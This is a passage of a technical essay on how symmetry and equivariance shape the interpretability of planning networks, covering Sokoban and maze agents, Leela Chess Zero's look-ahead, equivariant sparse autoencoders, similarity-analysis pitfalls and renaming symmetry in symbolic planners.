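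To counter the fading, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The network could then solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the dead-end level used to study backtracking. Before the change, it had solved the dead-end level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but 1.2 is probably correct, because the appendix reports that 1.2 worked and that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while the other activations changed chaotically. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well, which suggests that the other channels help to sustain long routes in ways that nobody has explained.

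### Why an exactly symmetric network cannot choose

Some of the DRC's asymmetry is useful, because an exactly symmetric network can get stuck between two plans. Suppose a state s looks the same after a transformation g, so that g·s = s. An equivariant policy then satisfies

π(s) = π(g·s) = g·π(s)

Any two moves that g exchanges must therefore have the same probability. If they are the two best moves, a network that always plays its most probable move cannot choose between them.

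Extra thinking time does not help. Write the update of the hidden state as h_{t+1} = F(h_t, s), where F is equivariant, and suppose that h_t is symmetric, so g·h_t = h_t. Then

g·h_{t+1} = F(g·h_t, g·s) = F(h_t, s) = h_{t+1}

If the hidden state starts at zero everywhere, it is symmetric and stays so for as long as the board does. While both are symmetric, the network can represent two mirror-image plans together or neither of them, but not just one.

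In the earlier example, a box and its target were in opposite corners of an open 3 × 3 area. If the agent is instead diagonally above and to the left of the box, and the rest of the board is symmetric about the diagonal through all three, mirroring the board in that diagonal leaves it unchanged. The reflection swaps "down" with "right", so it swaps the route that goes down first with the route that goes right first. A D4-equivariant network must therefore give both routes the same activation.

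A toy version of the winner-takes-all circuit shows how unequal weights break the tie. Let d and r be the activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square, and update them by

new d = a·d − 0.5·r + 0.25

new r = b·r − 0.5·d + 0.25

If both start at 0.5 and a = b, they stay equal. If a is 1.1 and b is 1, the gap grows to 0.05, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.45 over four updates. Taufeeque and colleagues explain the DRC's choice of "down" the same way, saying that it wins because it strengthens itself more. Training did not need to select for this bias, since random starting weights are never exactly equal and the competition amplifies small differences.

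One could test the bias on an almost symmetric level, such as one where the agent stands one square off the diagonal, and on its mirror image. If an equivariant network pushes the box down first in one level, it must push it right first in the other, whereas the DRC might push it down first in both.

### How rare are exact ties, and what else would break them?

Exact ties are very rare in Sokoban. The centre of a 10 × 10 board lies between squares, so every rotation moves the agent to a different square. The left-right and up-down mirrors do too, because their axes also run between squares. Only the two diagonal mirrors can leave a state unchanged, and only when the agent stands on the diagonal. If each of the 64 inner squares were wall or floor with equal probability, about one level in 130 million would have diagonally symmetric walls, and fewer still would also have symmetric box, target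 and agent positions. Real levels are less random, but the 900,000 training levels probably include few exact ties or none.

Two routes of equal length are exactly tied only if nothing else on the board breaks the symmetry between them, since an equivariant network can use any such difference to choose. Near-ties are more common because, apart from the summary of the whole board, information spreads only one square per layer. The routes for a box in a symmetric room can be almost perfectly tied until information about the surroundings arrives. This might be one reason seemingly irrelevant changes to a level sometimes make the DRC switch plans.

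A designer who wants exact rotation symmetry on this board can avoid ties by imposing C4 instead of D4. C4 does not include the diagonal mirrors, so the network can learn a rule such as "of two perpendicular directions, prefer the clockwise one". Under this rule, down beats right, left beats down, up beats left, and right beats up, and rotating the board leaves the rule unchanged. The DRC's bias does not follow such a rule, because its directions strengthen themselves unequally and C4 would require them to do so equally.

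With D4, the simplest remedy is to sample the move from the policy. The agent steps down or right with equal probability, and the new state is no longer symmetric, so the network can settle on one plan. Sampling doesn't help a robot that outputs a single steering angle. If a pillar is straight ahead and everything else is symmetric, an equivariant controller has to steer directly into it.

Adding a little random noise to the hidden state solves both problems, because competition between the plans can amplify the noise until one wins. Equivariant MuZero similarly breaks ties in its search at random. Another option is to add an input that marks one direction as preferred. The network remains equivariant as long as the mark rotates with the board, but it may learn to use the mark even when there is no tie. All of these remedies keep the weights exactly tied, so a researcher still needs to explain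 only one copy per orbit. This isn't possible with the DRC because its weights are unequal.

### A maze network with lopsided training data

Training data can also remove a symmetry in a task's rules. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a 15-layer convolutional network that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the agent always started in the bottom left corner and the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. Other than the identity, the only symmetry of the square that preserves both facts is the reflection that swaps up with right.

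When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the top right corner anyway. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy. A D4-equivariant network could not have learned this habit, because if it went to the top right of a maze, it would have to go to the top left when that maze was rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. It might still have learned another bad habit from the same data.

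Halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the position of the cheese. To test them, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the most likely move at the point where the routes diverge in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 channels are redundant rather than rotated copies of one another, so rotation symmetry would not make them easier to explain. Each channel can be symmetric on its own, because its mark for the cheese turns with the maze.

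In another experiment, setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right corner. So even if a channel marks the cheese the same way everywhere, its effect on the agent can depend on position, because later layers respond differently depending on where the mark is.

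The maze network's asymmetry can't come from a need to break ties between equally short routes. These mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares.

### Chess has less symmetry to use

The rules of chess break most of the board's symmetry. Pawns advance in only one direction, which rules out rotations and the mirror that swaps the two players' ends. Castling works differently on the king's two sides, so the left-right mirror is exact only after both players have lost the right to castle.

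*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero without the engine's search. The network treats each square as a token and always receives the board from the side of the player to move, with the pieces labelled as that player's or the opponent's. This input format imposes an exact symmetry between White and Black, which halves what a researcher has to explain.

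The experiments used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Patching activations from a slightly altered position into one layer, at the square where the third move (the player's second, after the opponent's reply) would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among 61 less relevant squares averaged 0.55. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network. One attention head often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands.

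Jenner and colleagues also found 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. A knight head attends to the squares a knight can reach in all directions, so its pattern is already roughly symmetric and has no separate rotated versions. The network's parts are organised by type of piece rather than by direction, as the DRC's are.

Chess also gives designers less reason to impose symmetry. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that adds a bias, computed from the whole position, to each attention score. Every pair of squares gets its own bias, so the network can treat the same knight's move differently in different parts of the board. In the paper's tests, this worked better than fixed biases, including relative ones. The architecture as a whole added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, a standard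 measure of playing strength.

Leela reuses some of its components across future moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks as far as the seventh move and handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. The head that carries information back from the third move also matters for the later ones. An explanation of one future move may therefore cover several, much as an explanation of one direction would cover several directions in a symmetric planner. This reuse is also imperfect, because the head matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move and the third move lands elsewhere, and much less in other kinds of puzzle.

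None of this is as complete as the account for Sokoban. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes earlier interpretability work on chess as mostly static and local, linking only certain attention heads to look-ahead.

Knowing how a network looks ahead may not be enough to predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network away from that preference made it solve 71.7% of them. A planner could likewise have exact mirrored copies of its look-ahead circuit and still play differently in mirrored positions if a later layer favours one side. A researcher who saw only the moves would wrongly conclude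 that the planning circuit was asymmetric.

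## Can interpretability tools use symmetry, and can symmetry mislead them?

If a task is symmetric, researchers can build that symmetry into the tools they use to examine the network, even if the network is only roughly symmetric. The most developed attempt modifies the sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding features. Tools that ignore symmetry can give misleading results on symmetric data.

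### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space, and ideally it corresponds to one feature. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of coefficients z, one per entry, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies the entries D by their coefficients and adds them up to get the reconstruction zD. Training minimises

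‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

where R(z) penalises the use of many entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions, called TopK SAEs, instead allow only K active entries at a time. Researchers already use SAEs on agents: *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies them to robots that follow written instructions, and *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) to agents that play a rule-learning game. Neither uses symmetry.

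Symmetric data fill the dictionary with copies of the same feature in different orientations. Suppose a network represents an L-shaped wall by a different direction in activation space for each of its four orientations. The sparsest description gives each orientation its own entry, so that only one entry has to be active at a time. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the number of entries per feature therefore grows with the size of the group. If every feature had eight versions under D4, a dictionary of 2,000 entries would hold only 250 different features, with no labels to show which entries were copies. If the dictionary is too small to hold every version, some entries become blends of several orientations that match none of them exactly.

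Under a continuous symmetry, a feature has infinitely many copies, so an SAE can keep using more entries to represent them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries on points around a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs, since each extra entry lowered the loss a little. Those entries might otherwise have gone to rarer features. Language models represent things like temperature and colour along curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that some SAE entries covered needlessly narrow ranges of these values, while others overlapped redundantly. They recommend looking for groups of entries that belong together instead of interpreting each one alone.

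*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) had already built such grouping into the tool. A group crosscoder takes the activation for an upright image and predicts the activations for all 32 of its rotated and reflected versions. Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. Two entries belong to the same family if rearranging the blocks of one makes it match the other. On a layer of InceptionV1, the method sorted features into much the same families that Olah and colleagues had assembled by eye. It also revealed the symmetry of each feature, such as the half-turn symmetry of line detectors. The drawback is that every entry becomes 32 times as long.

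### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic avoid this growth by separating an image's content from its rotation. For C4, let g be a quarter turn, gᵖ be p quarter turns, and ψ(x) be the base network's activation for image x.

1. Choose one orientation of each image as the canonical one, and call it x.
2. Train a single matrix M to predict how activations change under rotation, by minimising the average of ‖ψ(gᵖ·x) − Mᵖψ(x)‖². One matrix is enough because every member of C4 is a repeated quarter turn.
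3. Separately, train an SAE to reconstruct the canonical activation ψ(x) from the activation for any orientation. The dictionary then has to describe canonical activations only.
4. To reconstruct the activation for a rotated image, reconstruct the canonical activation and multiply it by Mᵖ.

A linear encoder sometimes failed to learn step 3, so the encoder has two layers. The decoder is still linear, so its output is a sum of dictionary entries.

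M is fitted to the base network's activations, so the method adapts to that network. M starts as the identity matrix, which is correct if rotation doesn't change the activations. If the network keeps rotated copies of a feature in separate channels, M can learn to swap those channels. Multiplying a dictionary entry by M shows how rotation affects that feature. The entry stays the same if the feature is invariant and changes if it depends on orientation.

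The table compares the share of variance in the rotated activations explained by M with the share explained by assuming that rotation changes nothing.

| Base network | Learned M | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, images of shapes | 99.3% | 17.6% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, images of shapes | 99.8% | 66.8% |
| Vision transformer, images of shapes | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Galaxy encoder | 94.2% | 90.8% |
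| Blood-cell encoder | 88.3% | 77.7% |

For the convolutional autoencoder, rotation changes the activations a great deal, and M accounts for nearly all of the change. The 94.2% galaxy result is less impressive, because rotation left most of the variance unchanged and M explained only a little over a third of the variance that did change. For blood cells, M explained just under half.

### Are the features better?

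Reconstruction error can't settle this, so Erdogan and Lucic first used a toy model in which they knew the true features. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the data worse than the alternatives, but their dictionary entries were closer to the true features. The equivariant SAEs also had far fewer parameters than a group crosscoder or a widened ordinary SAE. In one variant, each feature had four orientations and the canonical one was random. The average cosine similarity between the true features and their matched entries was between 0.73 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

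They then trained probes on images containing four shapes, one in each quadrant. The 180 yes-or-no questions asked whether an image contained a given shape, in some cases with a given orientation, position or both. The probes used reconstructions built from a few of the most relevant dictionary entries. These are the F1 scores (1 is perfect) under D4 with 16 entries kept and K = 8, averaged over the three base networks:

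| Question about | Ordinary SAE | Wide ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.857 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.824 |
| Shape and position | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.597 |

Erdogan and Lucic also tried two other training objectives for the invariant SAE. One of the three equivariant versions scored best in 79 of the 80 combinations of question type, group and settings. The wide ordinary SAE scored best in the other, the shape-and-position row above.

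The large lead on orientation may be partly an artefact of how equivariant SAEs reconstruct their input. They produce roughly the same code for every orientation, so the reconstruction needs the rotation p as an extra input, whereas an ordinary SAE has to store the orientation in its code. The tests on real photographs avoid this problem because the type of a galaxy or blood cell doesn't depend on its orientation and the probes read the codes directly. In those tests, probes on equivariant SAEs were still the most accurate, although ordinary SAEs again tended to reconstruct better.

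These tests all used synthetic data or images, and none used an agent. A Sokoban level usually needs pushes in several directions even in its canonical orientation, so a planner's dictionary would still have separate entries for "box moves right" and "box moves up". The benefit would come from M, which should turn the first entry into the second and so let researchers identify the family without a search. The DRC would be a hard case because it uses different numbers of channels for different directions, so one matrix might fit it poorly.

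### Similarity scores that change when the function does not

Representational similarity analysis compares networks without matching their neurons. A researcher records a layer's activations for a set of inputs and computes the similarity, often the dot product, between the activations for every pair of inputs. These similarities form a representational similarity matrix (RSM), which the researcher compares with the RSM of another network or a brain. CKA, the score that Schlesinger and colleagues used to measure equivariance, is one way to compare RSMs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change an RSM, and neither does rotating or reflecting the activation space.

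Symmetric inputs can make two equally good codes look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four ReLU neurons that encode a direction. The neurons' preferred directions are a quarter turn apart, with the first at an angle φ from east. If φ is 0, east activates one neuron and north activates another, so the similarity between their representations is 0. If φ is 45°, each compass direction activates two neurons equally and neighbouring directions share one, so the similarity is 0.5. In general, the similarity between neighbouring directions is sin φ · cos φ. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in every case.

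Trained networks behaved the same way. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on one handwritten character at 180 angles, and the networks ended up with different values of φ. φ had no clear relation to reconstruction error (correlation 0.03), but the CKA score between two networks fell steeply as their values of φ moved apart (correlation −0.91). The codes do differ, so the RSM is misleading only if a researcher takes it as evidence about function. Adding neurons with the same broad tuning reduces the problem. The largest possible change in similarity is 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But noisy training can undo this by aligning many neurons along four effective directions.

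Parameter symmetries can distort RSMs as well. An RSM sums contributions from every neuron, including those that later layers ignore. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the neuron's contribution to the RSM grows a hundredfold. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show this effect on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two-neuron networks solved it in two ways, with nearly uncorrelated RSMs. Theiss and colleagues took a network of one type and added a neuron from the other type with an outgoing weight of zero, then duplicated and rescaled that neuron. The network's function stayed the same, but its RSM moved towards that of the other type.

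Such rescaling could distort a symmetry test on an agent. Suppose a ReLU agent has four direction features that are exact rotated copies, and we scale up only "north" in this way. The agent's behaviour is still equivariant, but rotating the maze now moves activity between one large feature and three small ones, which lowers the CKA score between the original and rotated mazes. Scaling every feature to the same variance over a full set of rotated mazes would fix this example. Theiss and colleagues offer a more general remedy for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, all networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same RSM, though ordinary training may not reach such a network.

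### A probe and an intervention that disagree

In an exploratory forum report from 2026, probing and activation swapping gave different results on a classifier of gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or other massive objects that bend the light from behind them. The classifier passes the output of a D4-equivariant encoder through a fixed physics calculation and then an ordinary image network. The author compared it with a version that had an ordinary encoder. At one layer, probes identified which member of D4 had transformed the image about equally well in both models, but swapping activations between orientations affected the output 3.6 times as much in the model with the ordinary encoder. The author suspects that the physics calculation smooths away detail that the swap relies on but leaves enough for the probe. However, the ordinary encoder's reconstruction error was 13 times larger,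 and the author warns that this difference could explain the whole result. The two probes also used different preprocessing. The report is therefore a reason to use both tools, but it isn't evidence that equivariance makes their results differ.

### Testing an agent by transforming a patch

For an agent, the most direct test is to transform an intervention along with the board and see whether its effect transforms too. Write π(s; u) for the agent's action probabilities on board s after a researcher replaces some activations with u. Let T_g be the map that turns activations for a board into activations for the board rotated by g. It moves each value to its new square and also mixes channels, as M does. If the mechanism is equivariant, then

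π(g·s; T_g u) = g·π(s; u)

In the three-by-three maze from the introduction, the agent's first move is east, and rotating the maze a quarter turn anticlockwise changes that move to north. The test could run as follows.

1. Make a second maze s′ that differs from s in one wall, so that the best first move is north. Check that the agent chooses correctly in both mazes and in their rotated versions. Avoid mazes with ties between equally good moves.
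2. Fit T_g on other mazes. Then run the agent on g·s and replace the whole layer with T_g applied to the activations from s. The action probabilities should barely change. If they do change, T_g misses something that later layers use, however much variance it explains.
3. Copy the channels under study from the run on s′ into the run on s. Suppose this changes the first move from east to north.
4. Transform those copied activations with T_g and insert them into the matching channels during the run on g·s. The first move should now change from north to west.

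The patch in step 3 must cover only part of the layer. In a feedforward network without skip connections, replacing a whole layer with activations from s′ reproduces the agent's behaviour on s′, which gives no information about individual channels. In a recurrent agent such as the DRC, the researcher also has to rotate the whole history of observations and patch both runs at the same tick.

If the patch works on s but its transformed version fails on g·s, the agent may use another mechanism in that orientation, or T_g may be inaccurate. Recording a patch directly from a run on g·s′ helps distinguish these explanations, because its values do not come from T_g. If the recorded patch works in the same channels, T_g is probably inaccurate. If it also fails, the agent may use other channels in that orientation.

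A successful patch also needs controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated activations as a control, and warns that several circuits can implement the same behaviour. Another control uses symmetry by applying the wrong rotation to the patch. If a patch turned by 180 degrees still sends the agent west, the effect depends little on the quarter turn.

Partial patches can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such a state can activate normally idle pathways, which may produce the predicted move for the wrong reason. The researcher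 should therefore check how far the patched activations are from natural ones, especially after T_g has added its own errors.

Finally, the researcher can try the procedure on a network whose symmetry is known. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) tested a different symmetry measure this way on a C4-equivariant digit classifier. Averaging that network's features over the four rotations makes them exactly invariant, so the measure should give 0 for rotation. The three values were 0.000, 0.000 and −0.009, and the measure still detected differences between digits in the same features. A small planner with tied weights, such as SymVIN, could serve the same purpose here. Its architecture fixes T_g exactly, so a failure at step 4 would mean that the test is faulty.

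## What symmetry is left when an agent has no grid?

An agent that stacks blocks or delivers packages may have no map to rotate, but its task often still has a symmetry, because the names of the objects are arbitrary. If we rename the objects in a problem, a correct plan stays correct as long as we rename them in the plan too. For example, if a correct plan begins by loading package 1 into truck 2, and we swap the names "package 1" and "package 3" everywhere in the problem, a correct plan for the new problem begins by loading package 3 into truck 2.

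### How much renaming can save

The group here contains every permutation of n names, so it has n! members. Eight objects already give 40,320 permutations.

Suppose a layer takes one number per object and returns one number per object. An ordinary weight matrix W has n² free weights. Equivariance under a permutation σ requires

W[σ(i), σ(j)] = W[i, j]

Some permutation turns any object into any other, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some permutation also turns any pair of different objects into any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be equal. That leaves two free weights, a and b, and each output is

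y_i = a·x_i + b·(x_1 + … + x_n)

*A Practical Method for Constructing Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons for Arbitrary Matrix Groups* (Finzi, Welling and Wilson, 2021) recovers this known result as a special case of a general algorithm. With 16 objects, the layer has 2 free weights instead of 256. On a board, rotations and reflections divide the number of weights by at most eight, but here the reduction grows with the number of objects.

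This layer is too simple for a planner, because each output depends only on the object's own number and the total. It can't represent that package 1 is in truck 2, because that requires a number for each pair of objects. An ordinary layer from pairs to pairs has n⁴ weights, or 65,536 for 16 objects. Equivariance leaves at most 15 independent weights, one for each pattern of same and different objects across the four positions (two in the input pair and two in the output pair). A researcher would have at most 15 kinds of connection to explain between two such channels, however many objects the problem contained.

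### What each fact takes away

Each fact that distinguishes two otherwise interchangeable objects removes some of a problem's symmetry. Five packages at the same depot with the same destination can be renamed in 5! = 120 ways without changing the problem. If one package has a different destination, only the other four are interchangeable, which leaves 24 renamings. If one of those four starts at a different depot, six renamings are left.

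*Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) uses test domains from both ends of this range. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers has to carry all the balls from one room to another, so any permutation of the balls leaves the problem unchanged. In Blocksworld, the agent has to stack all the blocks in a given order, so every renaming of the blocks except the identity changes the problem.

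The set of Blocksworld problems is still fully symmetric, because renaming the blocks turns one problem into another. The same was true of the set of all mazes, even though individual mazes are rarely symmetric. An equivariant planner may therefore have matching features for different blocks, but a researcher has to compare two differently named versions of a problem to find them.

Interchangeable objects also create ties, like the one that stops an exactly symmetric Sokoban network from choosing between mirrored routes. At the start of a Gripper problem, an equivariant policy has to give every ball the same probability of being picked up first. Any ball will do, so the policy can pick one at random.

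### Training a planner to ignore names

PlanGPT is a transformer that reads a list of facts and writes a plan. Fritzsche and colleagues showed how much it can depend on object names by renaming the objects in its test problems. In Blocksworld, its success rate hardly changed (99.6% before and 99.4% after). In Visitall, where an agent has to visit every cell of a grid, it fell from 93.8% to 0%. The researchers tried only one random renaming per domain, but the drop is too large to be an accident of that choice. The original names, such as "loc-x1-y2", contained each cell's coordinates, and PlanGPT had relied on these instead of the facts about which cells are connected.

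Fritzsche and colleagues then built planners called SymT, which handle two symmetries in different ways:

- **The order of the facts.** SymT's encoder turns each fact into one vector and receives no information about its position in the list. Reordering the facts therefore only reorders the vectors. This symmetry is imposed.
- **The names of the objects.** During training, SymT processes two copies of each problem with different names. Besides the usual prediction loss, it minimises the squared differences between the two copies' attention scores and between parts of their hidden states. This symmetry is learned, so nothing guarantees that it is exact.

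Only part of each hidden state has to match, so the rest can hold the names the network needs to write the plan. One version of SymT writes plans, and another estimates the number of steps left, which a simple program uses to choose the action with the lowest estimate.

The table shows the share of problems larger than any in training or validation that each planner solved, using its best method of generating plans. In Logistics, trucks deliver packages within cities and aeroplanes deliver them between cities.

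| Domain | Size in training | Size in test | PlanGPT | SymT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 blocks | 9–17 blocks | 0% | 13% |
| Gripper | 2–8 balls | 12–42 balls | 0% | 79% |
| Visitall | 1–16 cells | 24–121 cells | 2% | 64% |
| Logistics | 1–5 goals | 7–15 goals | 0% | 0% |

SymT has 7 or 16 million weights, depending on the version, and PlanGPT has 117 million, so size doesn't explain SymT's advantage. However, in all of SymT's best results, a program ruled out illegal actions, and in Gripper and Visitall it also carried out each action and gave the network the new state. When the plan-writing version had to produce the whole plan unaided, it solved 7% of the larger Blocksworld problems and none in the other domains.

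Larger Logistics problems were too hard for every planner. Fritzsche and colleagues note that graph neural networks, which have renaming symmetry built in, also fail on Logistics because of limits on what they can express. On Logistics problems of about the training size, PlanGPT solved 44% and SymT solved 26%.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the renaming loss. Training was much more stable with this loss, since only one run diverged, compared with 19 without it. But the loss increased the number of problems solved mainly for the version that estimates distances. Much of the plan-writing version's advantage may therefore come from its other changes, such as ignoring the order of the facts.

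Fritzsche and colleagues measured performance and did not reverse-engineer the planners. SymT would be a good model to reverse-engineer, because its training directly encourages attention patterns that stay the same when the names change. A researcher could check how well these patterns match on new problems before assuming an explanation carries over.

### A transformer that climbs trees

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reverse-engineers a smaller planner that works without a grid. The planner is a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The network receives a list of edges, a goal and the root, and must output the path from the root to the goal. It output the exact path for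 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 numbers to 16 nodes and it trained on only 150,000 trees.

The network works backward from the goal. Suppose the edges are 7→2, 7→9, 2→4 and 4→5, the root is 7 and the goal is 5.

1. The first layer combines the two ends of each edge, so the position of the "5" in 4→5 now also contains "4". It also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network will predict the next node.
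2. The head in the second layer looks for the edge that leads into 5 and copies its other end, 4, to the last position.
3. The third layer does the same for 4 and finds 2.
4. The fourth layer does the same for 2 and finds 7, the root. The path from 7 to the goal therefore starts with 2.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this deduction heads. To test this explanation, they replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head writes only that node, the swap should not reduce the network's performance. For paths of up to five edges, performance stayed nearly the same.

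Six layers can climb only five edges this way, so the network climbs parts of longer paths in parallel. It uses other nodes as subgoals and climbs from them at positions that no longer contain useful information, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The last layers then join the pieces of path. Replacing the activations at the register tokens had almost no effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones. When the parallel search also fails, the last two layers favour children of the current node that are not dead ends.

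Brinkmann and colleagues don't report testing whether the network respects renaming. Their description of a deduction head assumes that it does, because a single rule, "find the edge into this node and copy its other end", covers the whole orbit of 16 numbers.

The register tokens don't fit this pattern. The one at position 36 usually picks node 6 as its subgoal, unless 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. If the network were exactly equivariant under renaming, each position would pick every number equally often across random trees. The network is therefore only partly symmetric, so renaming the nodes should change which subgoals it picks and perhaps which long paths it gets wrong.

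This asymmetry may be useful, like the Sokoban network's preference for "down". The network has to select subgoals at the register tokens before the goal appears in the input, and these subgoals cover more of the tree if they differ. Biasing each position toward a different number is a simple way to spread them out. An equivariant network could instead spread them out by choosing according to the order of the edges.

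### Other networks that search graphs

Trees are easy to search backward because each node has only one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) studied directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents, and found that small transformers search from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it (or nodes that can reach it), and each layer merges overlapping sets. Starting from single edges, five rounds of merging could cover paths of 32 steps if every merge doubled the reach, but many merges were smaller than they could have been. The analysis found this algorithm in almost all the test problems it examined, but not in an untrained network.

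As part of this analysis, the researchers replaced a node's name with an unused one throughout the input. An attention score compares a query from one position with a key from another, and they recomputed it using the new query with the old key, or the reverse. If the score changed substantially, the head was using that name to match the two positions. The same data could also test for symmetry, because an equivariant head's score should stay the same when both the query and the key are new.

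The small transformers learned less reliably as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not help. Among eight-layer models trained with 14 random seeds per graph size, the share that learned the task fell almost to zero for the largest graphs.

*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a different algorithm in two-layer transformers that predict shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. The first layer seems to position the graph's edges so that those near each other in the graph are also near each other in the layer's representation. The distances closely match those from a spectral embedding, which computes coordinates for the edges from a matrix recording which of them share a node. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current node and others to edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a procedure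 that repeatedly follows whichever edge at the current node lies closest to any edge at the target. Without using the network, the procedure solved 99.32% of test problems, compared with the network's 99.42%.

The close scores are weak evidence that the network uses this procedure, because any two methods that are right 99% of the time will mostly agree. The results on network size provide some further support. The procedure needs about one dimension per edge, and the graphs have up to 45 edges. As predicted, networks with 64 or more dimensions learned the task, while one with 32 failed unless the graphs had fewer edges. But Cohen and colleagues report no intervention on the edge distances, so there is less causal evidence for this procedure than for the tree-climbing circuit.

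They also renamed the nodes at random throughout training, and averaged the edge distances over 100 random renamings of each graph before comparing them with the spectral embedding. Averaging makes the common pattern easier to see, but it also removes anything specific to particular names, so the match doesn't show how symmetric the network is.

Climbing from the goal, merging reachable sets and following spectral distances can all be equivariant under renaming the nodes. As with group multiplication, a researcher can't predict the algorithm from the symmetry alone. Mathematical work on what transformers can learn has also moved from trees to general graphs. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies path-finding in trees by networks that write out their intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies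 depth-first search, which also requires a network to remember visited nodes and back out of dead ends. Both papers offer theories of learning and do not reverse-engineer a trained planner.

### Constraints that are not symmetries

Some regularities in a task relate its answers without transforming its inputs. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, call these symmetries too, and argue that learning them is what makes a network generalise. Besides modular arithmetic, they studied two kinds of task:

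- **Graph distances.** The network learns the distances between some pairs of nodes in a fixed graph, such as a cycle or a lattice, and has to predict the rest. If b lies on a shortest path from a to c, then d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c). Hwang and Park call this the triangle equality.
- **Comparisons.** The network learns facts such as "John is older than Mary" and has to infer others. The rule here is transitivity: if a < b and b < c, then a < c.

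They measured how much the network's predictions violated each rule. For distances, they combined the network's predicted probabilities for d(a, b) and d(b, c) into a prediction for the sum, and compared that with its direct prediction for d(a, c). For comparisons, they checked whether the log odds for a against b and for b against c added up to the log odds for a against c.

The network first memorised the training examples. Then its violations of the rule fell, and its accuracy on unseen examples rose to 100%. Later, its internal representations of the nodes or people settled into an orderly shape, such as a ring for a cycle. Across 20 runs per task, networks generalised perfectly once violations fell below a threshold, though not an exact one. Penalising violations made them generalise sooner.

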